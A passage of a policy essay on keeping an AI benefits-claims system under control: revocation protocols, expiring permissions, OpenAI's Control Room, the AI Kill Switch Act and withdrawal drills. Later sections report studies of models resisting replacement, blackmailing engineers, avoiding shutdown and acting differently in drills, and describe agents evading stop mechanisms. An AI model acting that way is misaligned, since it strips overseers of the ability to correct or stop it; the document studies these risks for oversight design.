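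A second supplier is also less useful if the first is far more capable. Suppose the first supplier's system makes errors in 0.1% of claims and the second's in 4%. Moving 6,000 claims a week from one to the other would add 234 wrong decisions, so the agency head would hesitate to switch unless the first system's fault was serious. The agency could compensate by having the second system refer difficult claims to examiners, but only as many as they can handle. The Pentagon had less reason to worry about such a gap because it could choose among several leading models.

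The mandate could add these clauses:

21. A second supplier, using a different underlying model, decides at least 2,000 of the 8,000 claims a week and must be able to take over the rest within three weeks. The two systems share the limit in clause 4. If either supplier leaves, the other may decide up to 10,000 claims a week until it has cleared the backlog.
22. The agency owns the prompts, workflows, test claims and decision records, and keeps copies in formats that another supplier can use. This applies to every contractor and subcontractor.
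23. The agency may end either contract without giving a reason. If it asks, the departing supplier must continue at the existing price for up to six months and help move the work.
24. Examiners compare the two models' errors every year and publish how many they share. Ending the second supplier's contract without a successor takes the signatures of three key holders.

The agency will need to rehearse the takeover to find out whether three weeks is realistic. It will also face pressure to save the money. Suppose the first vendor offers in the third year to decide all 8,000 claims for what it now charges for 6,000 if the agency drops the second supplier. The agency would save at least 1.2 million a year, and claimants would notice no difference until the agency next had to switch the system off.

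## Making a revocation take effect

Suppose the head of the benefits agency withdraws the first supplier's authority, and the supplier confirms a minute later that it has stopped the system. The post room still holds about 120 refusal letters, a working day's worth. An agent that checks addresses still has the credential the system gave it. A scheduled job will keep closing claims when the 14-day reply period ends, although clause 9 says no deadline should run until an examiner has the file.

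Agency law dealt with a version of this problem in Summers v Solomon (1857). A jeweller's manager regularly ordered stock, and his employer paid for it. After leaving the job, the manager ordered more in his former employer's name and disappeared with it. The employer had to pay because he had never told the supplier that the manager no longer acted for him. When the agent is an AI, the other party is often a program, which will keep accepting the agent's work until someone changes the program.

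### What outlives the order

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains that the usual signs of a stopped agent each cover only part of what the agent set in motion. An acknowledged cancellation shows only that a service accepted the request. When a process exits, its queued messages and reservations remain. Revoking a credential disables it, but the agent may already have used it to create another credential or to prepare a payment that nobody will check again. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) adds that a sub-agent can carry on after its parent has changed plans, and that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown.

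Shutting down everything the system has touched would go too far. Suppose one printing agent produces letters for both of the agency's suppliers. Shutting it down would stop the second supplier's letters too, but if it keeps running, the first supplier's letters might go out under the second supplier's authority.

### Zhu and Wang's protocol

The protocol starts by retiring the grant in a central record. Each grant has a version number, as in Shajari's scheme, so the record might retire version 7 and move on to version 8. From then on, nobody can issue, pass on or enlarge a permission under version 7, but existing permissions still work for now. The entry that retires version 7 also fixes the list of systems through which it could still be used and the list of messages already in transit.

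The agency then identifies the work that depends on version 7. A job can continue only if another grant is enough to authorise it, and only after a new decision covering exactly the same work. The printing agent can therefore keep printing the second supplier's letters, but any job that needed both suppliers' authority has to stop.

Next, every system that could still accept an action installs a barrier and from then on rejects anything that relies on version 7. For the agency, these systems are the bank, the post room, the claims database and the scheduler. Actions that a system accepted before its barrier was up still stand, even if version 7 had already been retired, but the system has to produce a receipt for each one.

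Messages in transit must be tracked separately. The database can have nothing left to send, and the post room nothing waiting, while a batch of letters is on its way from one to the other. The protocol gives each transfer a unique number and matches it to an acceptance, a rejection or an expiry. Comparing totals would not be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

Finally, a verifier combines the reports into one of three verdicts:

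- "Stopped" requires a complete set of reports, with every barrier in place and every transfer accounted for.
- "Not stopped" means the verifier has found something that can still act under the old grant.
- "Cannot tell" means that evidence is missing or contradictory.

If the verifier gets no reply, it never reports "stopped", however long it waits. A "stopped" verdict means only that version 7 of the grant can't authorise anything new at the listed systems. It doesn't recall letters already sent, and the same software may keep working under other grants.

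### What the tests show

Zhu and Wang wrote 17 test cases and registered the outcome they expected in each. Their program matched all 17 expected outcomes, some of which were failures. In two cases they only cancelled the task, and in a third they retired the grant but installed no barrier. In all three, a job already scheduled took effect after the program had acknowledged the cancellation. In two further cases they added the barrier, and it blocked the same job. The barrier also worked after a restart and against a process using an out-of-date copy of the records.

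A separate checking program agreed with all 17 results. Zhu and Wang then altered the test records in 44 ways, recalculating the checksums each time so that mismatched checksums would not reveal the change. The checker rejected all 44 altered versions.

However, Zhu and Wang built the protocol, the tests and the checker themselves. Everything ran locally with no outside provider, and the "effects" were harmless entries in a file. The results show that the program works as intended, but not that a bank or a cloud company could carry out its role in the protocol.

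The wider claim rests on a mathematical proof, which needs nine assumptions to guarantee that "stopped" is never false and two more to show that the protocol eventually finishes. The hardest assumptions to meet in practice are probably that the list of systems is complete and that every system on it can enforce a barrier. If an outside service can't report what it has accepted or refuse further work, the verdict may stay at "cannot tell" forever. An unlisted system is more dangerous, because the verifier may report "stopped" while that system is still acting.

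### Permissions that lapse

The agency can also issue permissions that expire unless renewed. In *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), a permission carries conditions such as "expires in 10 seconds", which the access system checks each time an agent uses the permission. The contents of an ordinary access token are fixed at issue, so the token can't adapt when circumstances change.

The table compares a standing permission, which lasts until someone revokes it, with one that lasts 15 minutes.

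| What goes wrong | Standing permission | 15-minute permission |
|---|---|---|
| The network fails | The order to revoke may not arrive, and the AI keeps its authority | The authority lapses within 15 minutes, even if nobody wanted that |
| Nobody is available to order a stop | The AI carries on | The AI carries on if software renews the permission, and stops if a person has to |
| The renewal service fails | Nothing changes | The AI stops until the service returns |
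| A queue has already accepted the work | The work goes ahead | The work goes ahead unless the queue checks again |

The first supplier's system decides 6,000 claims a week, or about 36 an hour if it runs day and night. If its credentials keep working for four days after a revocation, it can decide about 3,400 more claims. With permissions that expire after 15 minutes unless renewed, it can decide about nine, but an hour's failure of the renewal service delays between 27 and 36 claims. The agency can easily tolerate that delay, but a hospital might not want its monitoring system to stop whenever the network fails.

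Short-lived permissions don't replace the barriers, as the last row of the table shows. They also work only if the delegate can't change the clock that determines when they expire. When software renews a permission every 15 minutes, nobody reconsiders the grant, so the agency still needs the yearly decision in clause 6.

### OpenAI's Control Room

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI described a system called Control Room, which it uses to stop models across its research infrastructure. Each research job gets an identifier, and the software that runs a model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue before producing any output. If someone has stopped the job, Control Room denies permission. OpenAI says a job makes no further progress beyond 35 seconds after the instruction to stop, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*.

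OpenAI's Control Room can take up to 35 seconds to stop a model because it stores recent approvals to cope with the volume of requests. Each approval is in effect a permission that lasts at most 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks every request until it recovers. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the system already covered research on frontier models and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other work within days.

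CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research program can keep running after Control Room cuts off its access to the model. A script that an agent has already started might therefore finish its work, which is the problem that Zhu and Wang's barriers address. The article also notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results, and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms.

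The 35 seconds also exclude the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act. After Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, OpenAI took four days to find that its own agents were probably responsible.

### Who may order a stop

In May 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to decide before deployment who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it (Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*). It also said, in a post republished by New Business, that the people responsible should be "empowered and incentivised to intervene". An examiner whose colleagues blame her for every false alarm will hesitate to intervene, even if doing so is part of her job.

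After several incidents with AI agents, the NCSC published further advice on 20 August. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes it as interim advice that formal guidance will replace. The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity and, where possible, short-lived credentials. It says organisations should be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting off its network access and its connection to the model. It also warns against relying only on safeguards built into the model, because an agent may get around them.

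The evidence needed for a stop can depend on how long the stop lasts. Stopping the first supplier's system for an hour delays 36 claims, for a day about 860, and for a week 6,000. An hour's stop needs little more than a suspicion, so the agency could let monitoring software order one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor with a similar role in tests of a model built for long tasks. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue. But the user usually wants the task finished, so the agency should have someone else decide when to restart.

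A stop order should not require anyone else to agree that it is wise. The engineers who carry it out need to check only that it is genuine, as officers in a missile silo do with a launch order. These engineers should work for the agency rather than the vendor, because the vendor loses money while its system is off.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let the federal government order AI systems stopped. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems (Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)).

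According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offers them to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from them. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would carry out the order itself and confirm that it had done so, and officials could check through audits and inspections.

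An order would need one of several triggers. An overseer could recognise some of them without understanding the system's work, such as when the system sabotages an instruction to shut down or disables a monitor. Others require more judgement, such as when the system pursues a goal that the developer never intended. Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage would also count.

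Violations of the AI Kill Switch Act could bring fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). The bill was still under consideration on 16 September, when WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that the House was about to break until after the midterm elections. A rival bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

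### Stopping too late, or stopping too much

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law to deal immediately with a cyber intrusion. He also fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety.

His point about speed is strong for attacks that end within hours, and a trigger that requires 10 deaths acts only after people have been harmed. The point is weaker for faults that continue. If the first supplier's system gets 2% of its claims wrong, each week of delay in stopping it adds 120 wrong decisions. Stopping it in the tenth week still spares everyone who would have applied in the eleventh. The 1,200 people already affected need someone to reopen their claims, because a kill switch doesn't correct past decisions.

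A stop can also harm people who had nothing to do with the fault. If the government shuts down the model underlying the benefits vendor's product, 6,000 claims a week go undecided, even if the model has never mishandled a claim. The bill tries to limit such harm by requiring orders to be proportionate, so an order might disable only one capability. An order could also require the developer to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The agency should ask its vendor to keep the last version that passed the examiners' tests ready to run. If that version may have the same fault, only the second supplier or the examiners can take over the claims.

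### Keeping the switch out of the delegate's reach

All these methods assume that the delegate doesn't control the infrastructure used to stop it. Zhu and Wang allow for a hostile agent that hoards credentials, creates sub-agents just before a shutdown and mislabels its work, but they assume that it can't forge signatures, rewrite the central record or act outside the listed systems. Control Room can refuse to let a model run only if the software running the model requests permission, so OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside it. If a model were copied to someone else's computers, as in the "rogue deployment" that METR described, the software running the copy would not request permission.

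This assumption can fail. The agents in the July attack exploited weaknesses in OpenAI's shared research infrastructure. The more capable the AI, the more likely it is to find a route the engineers didn't list. The agency should therefore not let the AI or the vendor's staff maintain the access system, even if they would do it better than its own engineers.

The mandate could add four clauses:

25. The system's credentials, and any that it passes on, last at most 15 minutes. The agency's access system renews them only while the grant is in force and refuses any request that it cannot check. Neither the AI nor the vendor may administer the access system.
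26. The agency lists every place where the system's work can take effect, including the bank, the post room and the scheduler. Each must be able to reject work under a withdrawn grant. The system may not use a service that is not on the list.
27. Monitoring software may stop the system for an hour, and the examiner on duty may stop it for up to 24 hours on reasonable suspicion. The agency's engineers carry out the order without reviewing its merits. Only the head of the agency may extend the stop or end it early. Afterwards, the suppliers may exceed the limit in clause 4 until they have cleared the claims that it delayed.
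28. After any stop longer than an hour, an engineer reports "stopped", "not stopped" or "cannot tell" for each place on the list. Until all of them report "stopped", the post room holds the system's refusal letters for an examiner to check.

Clause 27 requires an examiner to be on duty at all times, because the system decides claims day and night. Covering all 168 hours of the week would take about five of the 50 examiners. The agency could instead share a duty desk with other agencies, or run the system only during office hours.

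## Rehearsing the withdrawal

On paper, the benefits agency can cut off its AI within 15 minutes and replace its first supplier within three weeks. Nobody has tried either, and each becomes less likely to work the longer it goes untested. Suppose each month there is a 3% chance that someone breaks the stop procedure without noticing, for instance by connecting the AI to a new payment service that isn't on the list in clause 26. After three years without a test, the chance that the procedure is broken is 67% (1 − 0.97^36). If the agency finds and repairs every break in a quarterly drill, the chance never rises above 9%.

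Skills fade as well. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres performed without AI, before and after the centres began using AI for other colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these patients before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the drop, but it suggests that people can get worse at a task within months of sharing it with an AI.

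An unused power also becomes less believable. The head of the agency doesn't know what would happen if she used it, which gives her a reason not to, and the vendor can work out that she is reluctant.

### Four kinds of exercise

The cheapest exercise is a discussion. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, describes a 60-minute role-play in which people make decisions about a fictional AI system used in a high-stakes setting. A discussion can reveal that nobody knows who is in charge. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* gives the hypothetical example of an analyst who spots a stolen password being used but doesn't know who can approve disabling the account.

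In a simulated stop, people carry out the procedure without affecting real work. Google has engineers role-play incidents, some re-created from real ones, according to O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)*. The agency could run a copy of its AI on old claims and order it to stop. But ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* notes that AI systems may respond differently under similar conditions, so a re-created incident may not unfold as the original did.

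A partial withdrawal gives some of the delegate's real work to someone else, and a full planned withdrawal takes all of it away from the delegate for a set time. Both test whether the principal can cope, which simpler exercises can't, but they can also hurt the people who depend on the work.

### Starting a power station without the grid

Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start their pumps, fans and controls. After a total blackout there is none, so grid operators rely on a few black-start units, which can start on their own, often with a battery or a diesel generator. Each unit sends power along a chosen line to a larger station, which can then start. Operators connect customers a few at a time to keep supply and demand in balance, and gradually join the separately powered areas together.

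NERC writes reliability standards for the North American grid, which become enforceable in the United States once FERC, the federal energy regulator, approves them. NERC's *EOP-005-3* requires companies that operate transmission lines to verify their restoration plans at least once every five years, using real events, simulations or tests. They must show, among other things, that the black-start units can energise the lines to the next stations and supply the first customers. The standard also requires them to test each black-start unit physically at least once every three calendar years by starting it without help from the grid.

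Nobody blacks out a region to test its whole restoration plan. Spain and Portugal had to use theirs on 28 April 2025, when both countries' mainland grids collapsed at 12:33 (ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*). Power Peak Digest reports that some first attempts at black start failed, but that eight islands of power were running in Spain by 15:30. Portugal's transmission system was fully restored just under 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's after about 15 and a half. Power from France and Morocco helped. According to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, units meant to be capable of a black start sometimes failed.

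The restoration still worked because it didn't depend on any one unit. But the inquiry by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, led to a call for mandatory black-start tests every three years, or sooner after significant changes to the equipment that controls voltage or protects the unit (Digital Substation). Like the recertification regimes, this combines a fixed schedule with a requirement to test again after changes.

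At the benefits agency, the examiners and the second supplier correspond to the black-start units. An examiner who can find a claimant's documents only by asking the AI is like a power station that needs the grid to start. She may easily decide 40 claims a week while the AI is running and still be unable to decide any when it is off.

### Netflix and the banks

Netflix tests its fallbacks by causing failures in its live service, a practice called fault injection. Around 2010, after it began moving to Amazon's cloud, it built Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down random servers during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. Because any server may be shut down, engineers have to design the service to survive without it.

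Netflix later rehearsed the loss of an Amazon region by moving its customers to other regions. When a real fault hit one of the regions in September 2015, Netflix reported only a brief disruption and credited the exercises. This is the company's own account, and we can't tell from it how Netflix would have done without the exercises. A later tool exposed a small share of users to a fault and compared them with a similar group who weren't exposed, which gives better evidence of the fault's effects.

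Netflix could do this because it had spare servers and because a failed experiment only interrupted someone's film. Banks have more to lose. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to have exit plans for technology services that support critical or important functions. The plans must be "sufficiently tested" and reviewed periodically, and they must allow a firm to leave a supplier without disrupting its business.

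The Bank of England similarly expects banks and insurers to test their exit plans for important suppliers, under a supervisory statement on outsourcing that took effect in 2022. The statement distinguishes a planned exit from a "stressed" one, such as when the supplier goes bankrupt. That distinction would be useful in an AI mandate, because the agency's job is much easier when a departing vendor helps for six months than when the vendor has just collapsed.

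But a bank can test an exit plan without leaving its supplier. The European Banking Authority's 2019 guidelines on outsourcing gave an analysis of the cost, resources and timing of a transfer as an example of a test. Such an analysis is closer to a discussion than to a black start, and the supplier's staff may have provided most of the estimates. A regulator that wants evidence of revocability should ask how much work has actually moved.

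### Drills for AI agents

On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency published voluntary advice on AI agents that exceed their instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's term, and it includes current systems.)

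National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* recommends preparations including drills, severity scores for incidents and outside auditors. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that organisations should have people and AI systems attack their controls before relying on them, using AI attackers only where a mistake couldn't harm critical systems. It also says organisations should check that the shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident.

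A laboratory that stops a training run mostly loses time and money, but if the benefits agency stopped its agents, people would be left without an income. The agency therefore has to practise carrying on without its agents as well as stopping them. It should also practise for agents that an outsider has taken over. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security company executive points out that the guide's definition of a control incident excludes actions caused by planted instructions, so an agency that drew its scenarios only from that definition would miss them.

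Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", which checks that agents told to stop have lost their access and are no longer doing anything. It says organisations should run the drill on agents working as a team and give them no access to systems until they pass. The article's main evidence is the July attack on Hugging Face.

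At the benefits agency, the main system, the address checker and the printing agent might each stop correctly when tested alone, but when they run together, the main system might pass a half-finished batch to the printing agent a second before stopping. The engineers should therefore give all three agents a shared batch, order them to stop midway, and check the bank's and the post room's records for new activity.

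Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about military systems, recommends measuring how long it takes to revoke authority across the whole deployment, and warns that an average can hide dangerous delays. If 99 of 100 permissions end within a minute and the last survives for four days, the average is still under an hour. The article also says operators should practise essential work without the AI so that they don't become too dependent on it to withdraw it. It reports one real case, in which the UK's AISI ended its July test runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers. AISI didn't then have to do the agents' work by hand, unlike some Pentagon staff, who went back to Excel.

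### One week in every quarter

Suppose the agency withdraws the AI from 800 of its 8,000 weekly claims for one week each quarter. The 50 examiners then decide 2,800 claims instead of 2,000, or 56 each instead of 40. The extra claims take 20 weeks of an examiner's time. If an examiner costs 2,000 a week, each drill costs 40,000 and the four drills a year cost 160,000, before any overtime premium.

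The examiners would also have to handle fifty-six claims if the AI lost the power to refuse claims under clause 11. Passing the drill therefore makes that penalty more credible, although refused claims are probably harder than average.

The agency needs to decide in advance what counts as a failure. Otherwise its managers can call a disappointing result a useful lesson.

| What the agency measures | Failed drill | Consequence |
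|---|---|---|
| The AI's last action on a withdrawn claim, from the bank's and post room's records | More than 15 minutes after the order, or "cannot tell" | The AI may not refuse claims until it passes a repeat drill |
| Claims the examiners decide during the week | Fewer than 2,700 of the 2,800 | The agency hires enough examiners within three months |
| Errors in 200 of the 800 withdrawn claims, which other examiners decide again | Six or more | Examiners retrain and take on more of the kinds of claim they got wrong |
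| Time taken to notice a fault that the auditor has secretly planted in a test file | More than two days | The agency changes its monitoring and repeats the test |

The last row covers detection, which a drill that begins with an order to stop would leave out. TechRadar reports that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. Being able to stop the model within 15 minutes would have made little difference in that case.

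The consequences have to fit the cause. If the examiners can't keep up, cutting the AI's workload straight away would give them even more to do. Suppose they manage only 2,500 claims, or 50 each. At that rate, deciding 2,800 would take 56 examiners, so the agency has to hire six more at a cost of 624,000 a year, and it will be tempted to lower the target instead.

The test for errors reliably detects only large increases in the error rate. If the examiners get 1% of claims wrong, a sample of 200 will contain six or more errors less than 2% of the time, so the agency will rarely fail them unfairly. If they get 5% wrong, they will fail 94% of the time. But if their error rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, the drill will detect it only about one time in five. Combining the results of several drills would help detect these smaller increases.

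The second supplier needs a different rehearsal. The agency can order it, without warning, to take over as many of the first supplier's claims as it can, while the first supplier decides the rest. If the second supplier's weekly total rises from 2,000 to 3,500, then 5,500, then 8,000, it has kept its promise to take over within three weeks, and no claimant has waited. In a real emergency, without the first supplier, the same weekly totals would have left a backlog of 7,000 claims.

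These exercises would add four clauses to the mandate:

29. For one week each quarter, the agency withdraws the AI from 800 claims. The national auditor draws the week by lot and the claims at random from the post room's list. The suppliers and the system's managers have no part in either choice.
30. Once a year, the second supplier takes over all the first supplier's claims for at least a week. On another working day, the agency withdraws both suppliers at once. They may afterwards exceed the limit in clause 4, up to 10,000 claims a week, until they have cleared any delayed claims.
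31. The national auditor sets the pass marks before each drill and publishes the results. A cancelled drill counts as a failed one.
32. Nobody may raise the system's ceiling while a failed drill awaits a successful repeat.

Clause 31 is there because the agency will most want to cancel in its busiest weeks, when a drill would tell it the most.

### When the delegate knows it is a drill

Models may behave differently when they suspect a test, so an AI that recognises a drill may comply only during drills. Drawing the week by lot helps, but examiners need some notice to arrange overtime and childcare, and if their managers put the dates in a calendar the AI can read, it can learn them too. The agency should keep the dates on paper or on a computer the AI can't reach, and send the AI exactly the same order it would send in a real withdrawal.

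A better precaution is to test the barriers instead of the AI's willingness to stop. During each drill, an engineer can try to issue a payment with the withdrawn permission and check that the bank rejects it. The bank's software will reject the payment whether or not the AI knows about the drill. But the test covers only the routes the engineer tries, so it won't reveal a hidden credential that the AI is saving for a real withdrawal.

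Whoever plans the drill can influence its result. About 1,000 of the AI's 8,000 weekly claims are difficult, so a random 800 should include about 100. If a difficult claim takes three times as long as an easy one, a vendor that picks only easy claims cuts the extra work by a fifth. The examiners then pass the drill, and the agency wrongly believes it has a fallback.

The vendor has more reason to do the opposite, because if it chooses the hardest claims and the busiest week, the examiners fail and its system looks indispensable. It could get a similar result in the supplier rehearsal by handing over incomplete files. An AI that schedules the agency's work could distort the drill in the same way without being asked, for example by sending its most troublesome claims to whoever is available. The auditor should therefore compare the 800 claims with those the AI kept that week, much as Netflix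 compares its two groups of users.

### From 800 claims to 8,000

An agency that passes every quarterly drill knows only that its examiners can handle a tenth of the AI's claims for a week. Even if each examiner could keep up 56 claims indefinitely, the agency would need 179 examiners to decide all 10,000, and it has 50. A partial drill also leaves most of the AI running. If examiners still use its search tool, or the printing agent still prepares their letters, the agency won't learn whether they could work without that help.

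Withdrawing all the AI for a week would reveal these problems, but it would be cruel. Even if the examiners handled 56 claims each, 7,200 people would be left waiting, and the suppliers would need more than three weeks to clear the backlog at 10,000 claims a week.

Clause 30 therefore limits the complete withdrawal to one working day. The AI decides about 1,140 claims a day. If the examiners decide 560 that day instead of their usual 400, about 980 claims are delayed, and the suppliers can clear them within four days. Examiners should choose the urgent cases without using the AI's ranking. By lunchtime they will probably have found out which files they can't open.

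Examiners' performance on one day is a poor guide to their performance in the twelfth week, when people are exhausted and some have resigned. The agency can use the quarterly drills to estimate the decline by recording overtime, sick leave and how many claims each examiner decides on Monday and on Friday. If the average is 56 claims but the pace falls from 65 on Monday to 45 on Friday, the examiners may be able to pass a one-week drill but not keep up for the "few weeks" on which clause 11 relies.

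## Deciding on renewal when the delegate influences the decision

Once a year, the head of the benefits agency must decide whether the AI is good enough to keep. The AI and its vendor can influence her at every stage. The system supplies much of its own performance record, so clauses 17 and 18 call for evidence from other sources. The vendor may propose the tests. Busy staff may ask the system to summarise the results and draft the renewal memo, and the system may argue for renewal when she questions it. Claimants who like getting an answer in ten minutes may campaign to keep it. All of this can happen without anyone lying, and some of it without any intention to influence her.

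### Winning renewal with an honest test

Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) shows how much someone can gain just by designing the test. In its example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a suspect and must report the result truthfully to a judge. The numbers in that example also work for a renewal decision.

Suppose the head of the agency thinks there is a 30% chance that the system is fit to keep, and will renew if that rises to at least 50%. Of 100 agencies in this position, 30 would have fit systems and 70 would have unfit ones. None would renew without a test, but a perfect test would lead the 30 with fit systems to renew.

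The vendor can do better with a test that passes all 30 fit systems and 30 of the 70 unfit ones. If her system passes, she knows it is one of 60, half of which are fit, so her belief that it is fit rises to exactly 50% and she renews. The other 40 systems fail and lose their grants. The vendor wins 60 renewals out of 100, even though every report is true and she knows how the test works and why the vendor chose it.

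No test could lead her to renew in more than 60% of cases. A test can raise or lower her belief, but her belief afterward has to average 30% across all the possible results. If she renews in a share p of cases, each time with a belief of at least 50%, then p × 50% can't exceed 30%, so p can't exceed 60%.

The vendor's test does not make her decision any more accurate. If 100 agencies all refused renewal without testing, they would be right 70 times. If they all followed the test, they would also be right 70 times, renewing 30 fit systems and rejecting 40 unfit ones.

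Such a test can look reasonable. Suppose an unfit system gets one difficult claim in ten wrong and a fit one gets them all right. One claim in eight is difficult, so a representative test of 64 claims contains about eight difficult ones. An unfit system gets all eight right 43% of the time (0.9^8). With 50 difficult claims, it would pass only 0.5% of the time.

The agency head can also protect herself by demanding stronger evidence. The table shows the best the vendor can do under different standards of evidence.

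| Belief she requires before renewing | Unfit systems renewed, out of 70 | Total renewals, out of 100 | Correct decisions, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | 100 | 30 |
| 50% | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| 75% | 10 | 40 | 90 |
| 90% | 3 | 33 | 97 |

In the top row, she depends on the system so heavily that she will renew it if there is even a 30% chance that it is fit. The vendor therefore wins every renewal without any test, and an informative test could only hurt the vendor.

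The vendor also has to know her standard. Robertson extends the example to a judge who especially dislikes one kind of mistake, and shows that the prosecutor's gain depends on knowing exactly how much the judge dislikes it. If the vendor aims for 50% and she requires 55%, the vendor wins nothing, so a vendor that is unsure has to design a stricter test.

If the person deciding on renewal knew how often results were falsified, she would trust each pass less, so falsifying them would not raise the vendor's total above 60. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses a similar problem, in which the body that publishes a report may be influenced by the person it serves. However, an agency rarely knows how often its information is false.

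### Asking a model whether to replace it

When staff let the system draft the renewal memo, they are asking it whether it should be replaced. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 23 models on this question in 1,000 invented scenarios. In each one, a candidate system scored slightly better on average than the system in use. The researchers gave each model the same scores twice and asked for a recommendation, once in the role of the system in use and once as the candidate.

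The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when assigned that role, but recommended switching when assigned the role of the replacement. The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and 13 of the 23 models exceeded 40%. Models often cited switching costs that the scenario did not mention when they were the old system, then dismissed those costs when they were the replacement. The bias was strongest when the replacement was less than two percentage points better, which is also when a real decision is hardest.

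The models may just have argued for whichever side the prompt gave them, as a lawyer would. Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that they measured choices in stylised scenarios, not motives. Newer models have since replaced many of those they tested. But a biased memo misleads the agency whatever caused the bias.

A low score doesn't make a model a good adviser either. In a separate comparison based on real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, including weaker ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its own successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although Claude had the better results of the two.

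Vendors may create such preferences without meaning to. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five openly available models on statements about what "I" refers to, none of which mentioned preferences or values. Models that learned to identify with their weights (the numbers that training produces) became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to delete them. Models that learned to identify with their model family became more protective of the family but more willing to accept other changes. These choices were also hypothetical, but the results suggest that a buyer should ask how a vendor trains its model to describe itself.

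Biased advice can sound sensible. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model that researchers deliberately trained to value its own continued operation. In one test, it played a university help-desk assistant during an account migration. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, and the model kept recommending that the university leave the assistant available, citing its troubleshooting experience and the risks of the transition. It didn't refuse or deceive. A good assistant might give the same reasons, so a reader can't tell from the note alone whether they are sound.

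### Do models act against their own replacement?

In some experiments, models have gone further than giving biased advice. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes Anthropic's system card on a 2025 test in which Claude Opus 4 received emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that in a study of 16 models, most resorted to blackmail or something similar when researchers removed less harmful options.

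Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs of one evaluation, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in that evaluation. It also warns that training a model on situations close to a test can improve its score without improving its behaviour elsewhere.

In another experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that this is weak evidence of a general tendency. The experiment used a single, harmless task, and an instruction to allow the shutdown nearly eliminated the behaviour in o3 and GPT-5, but not in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models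 by explaining how to comply.

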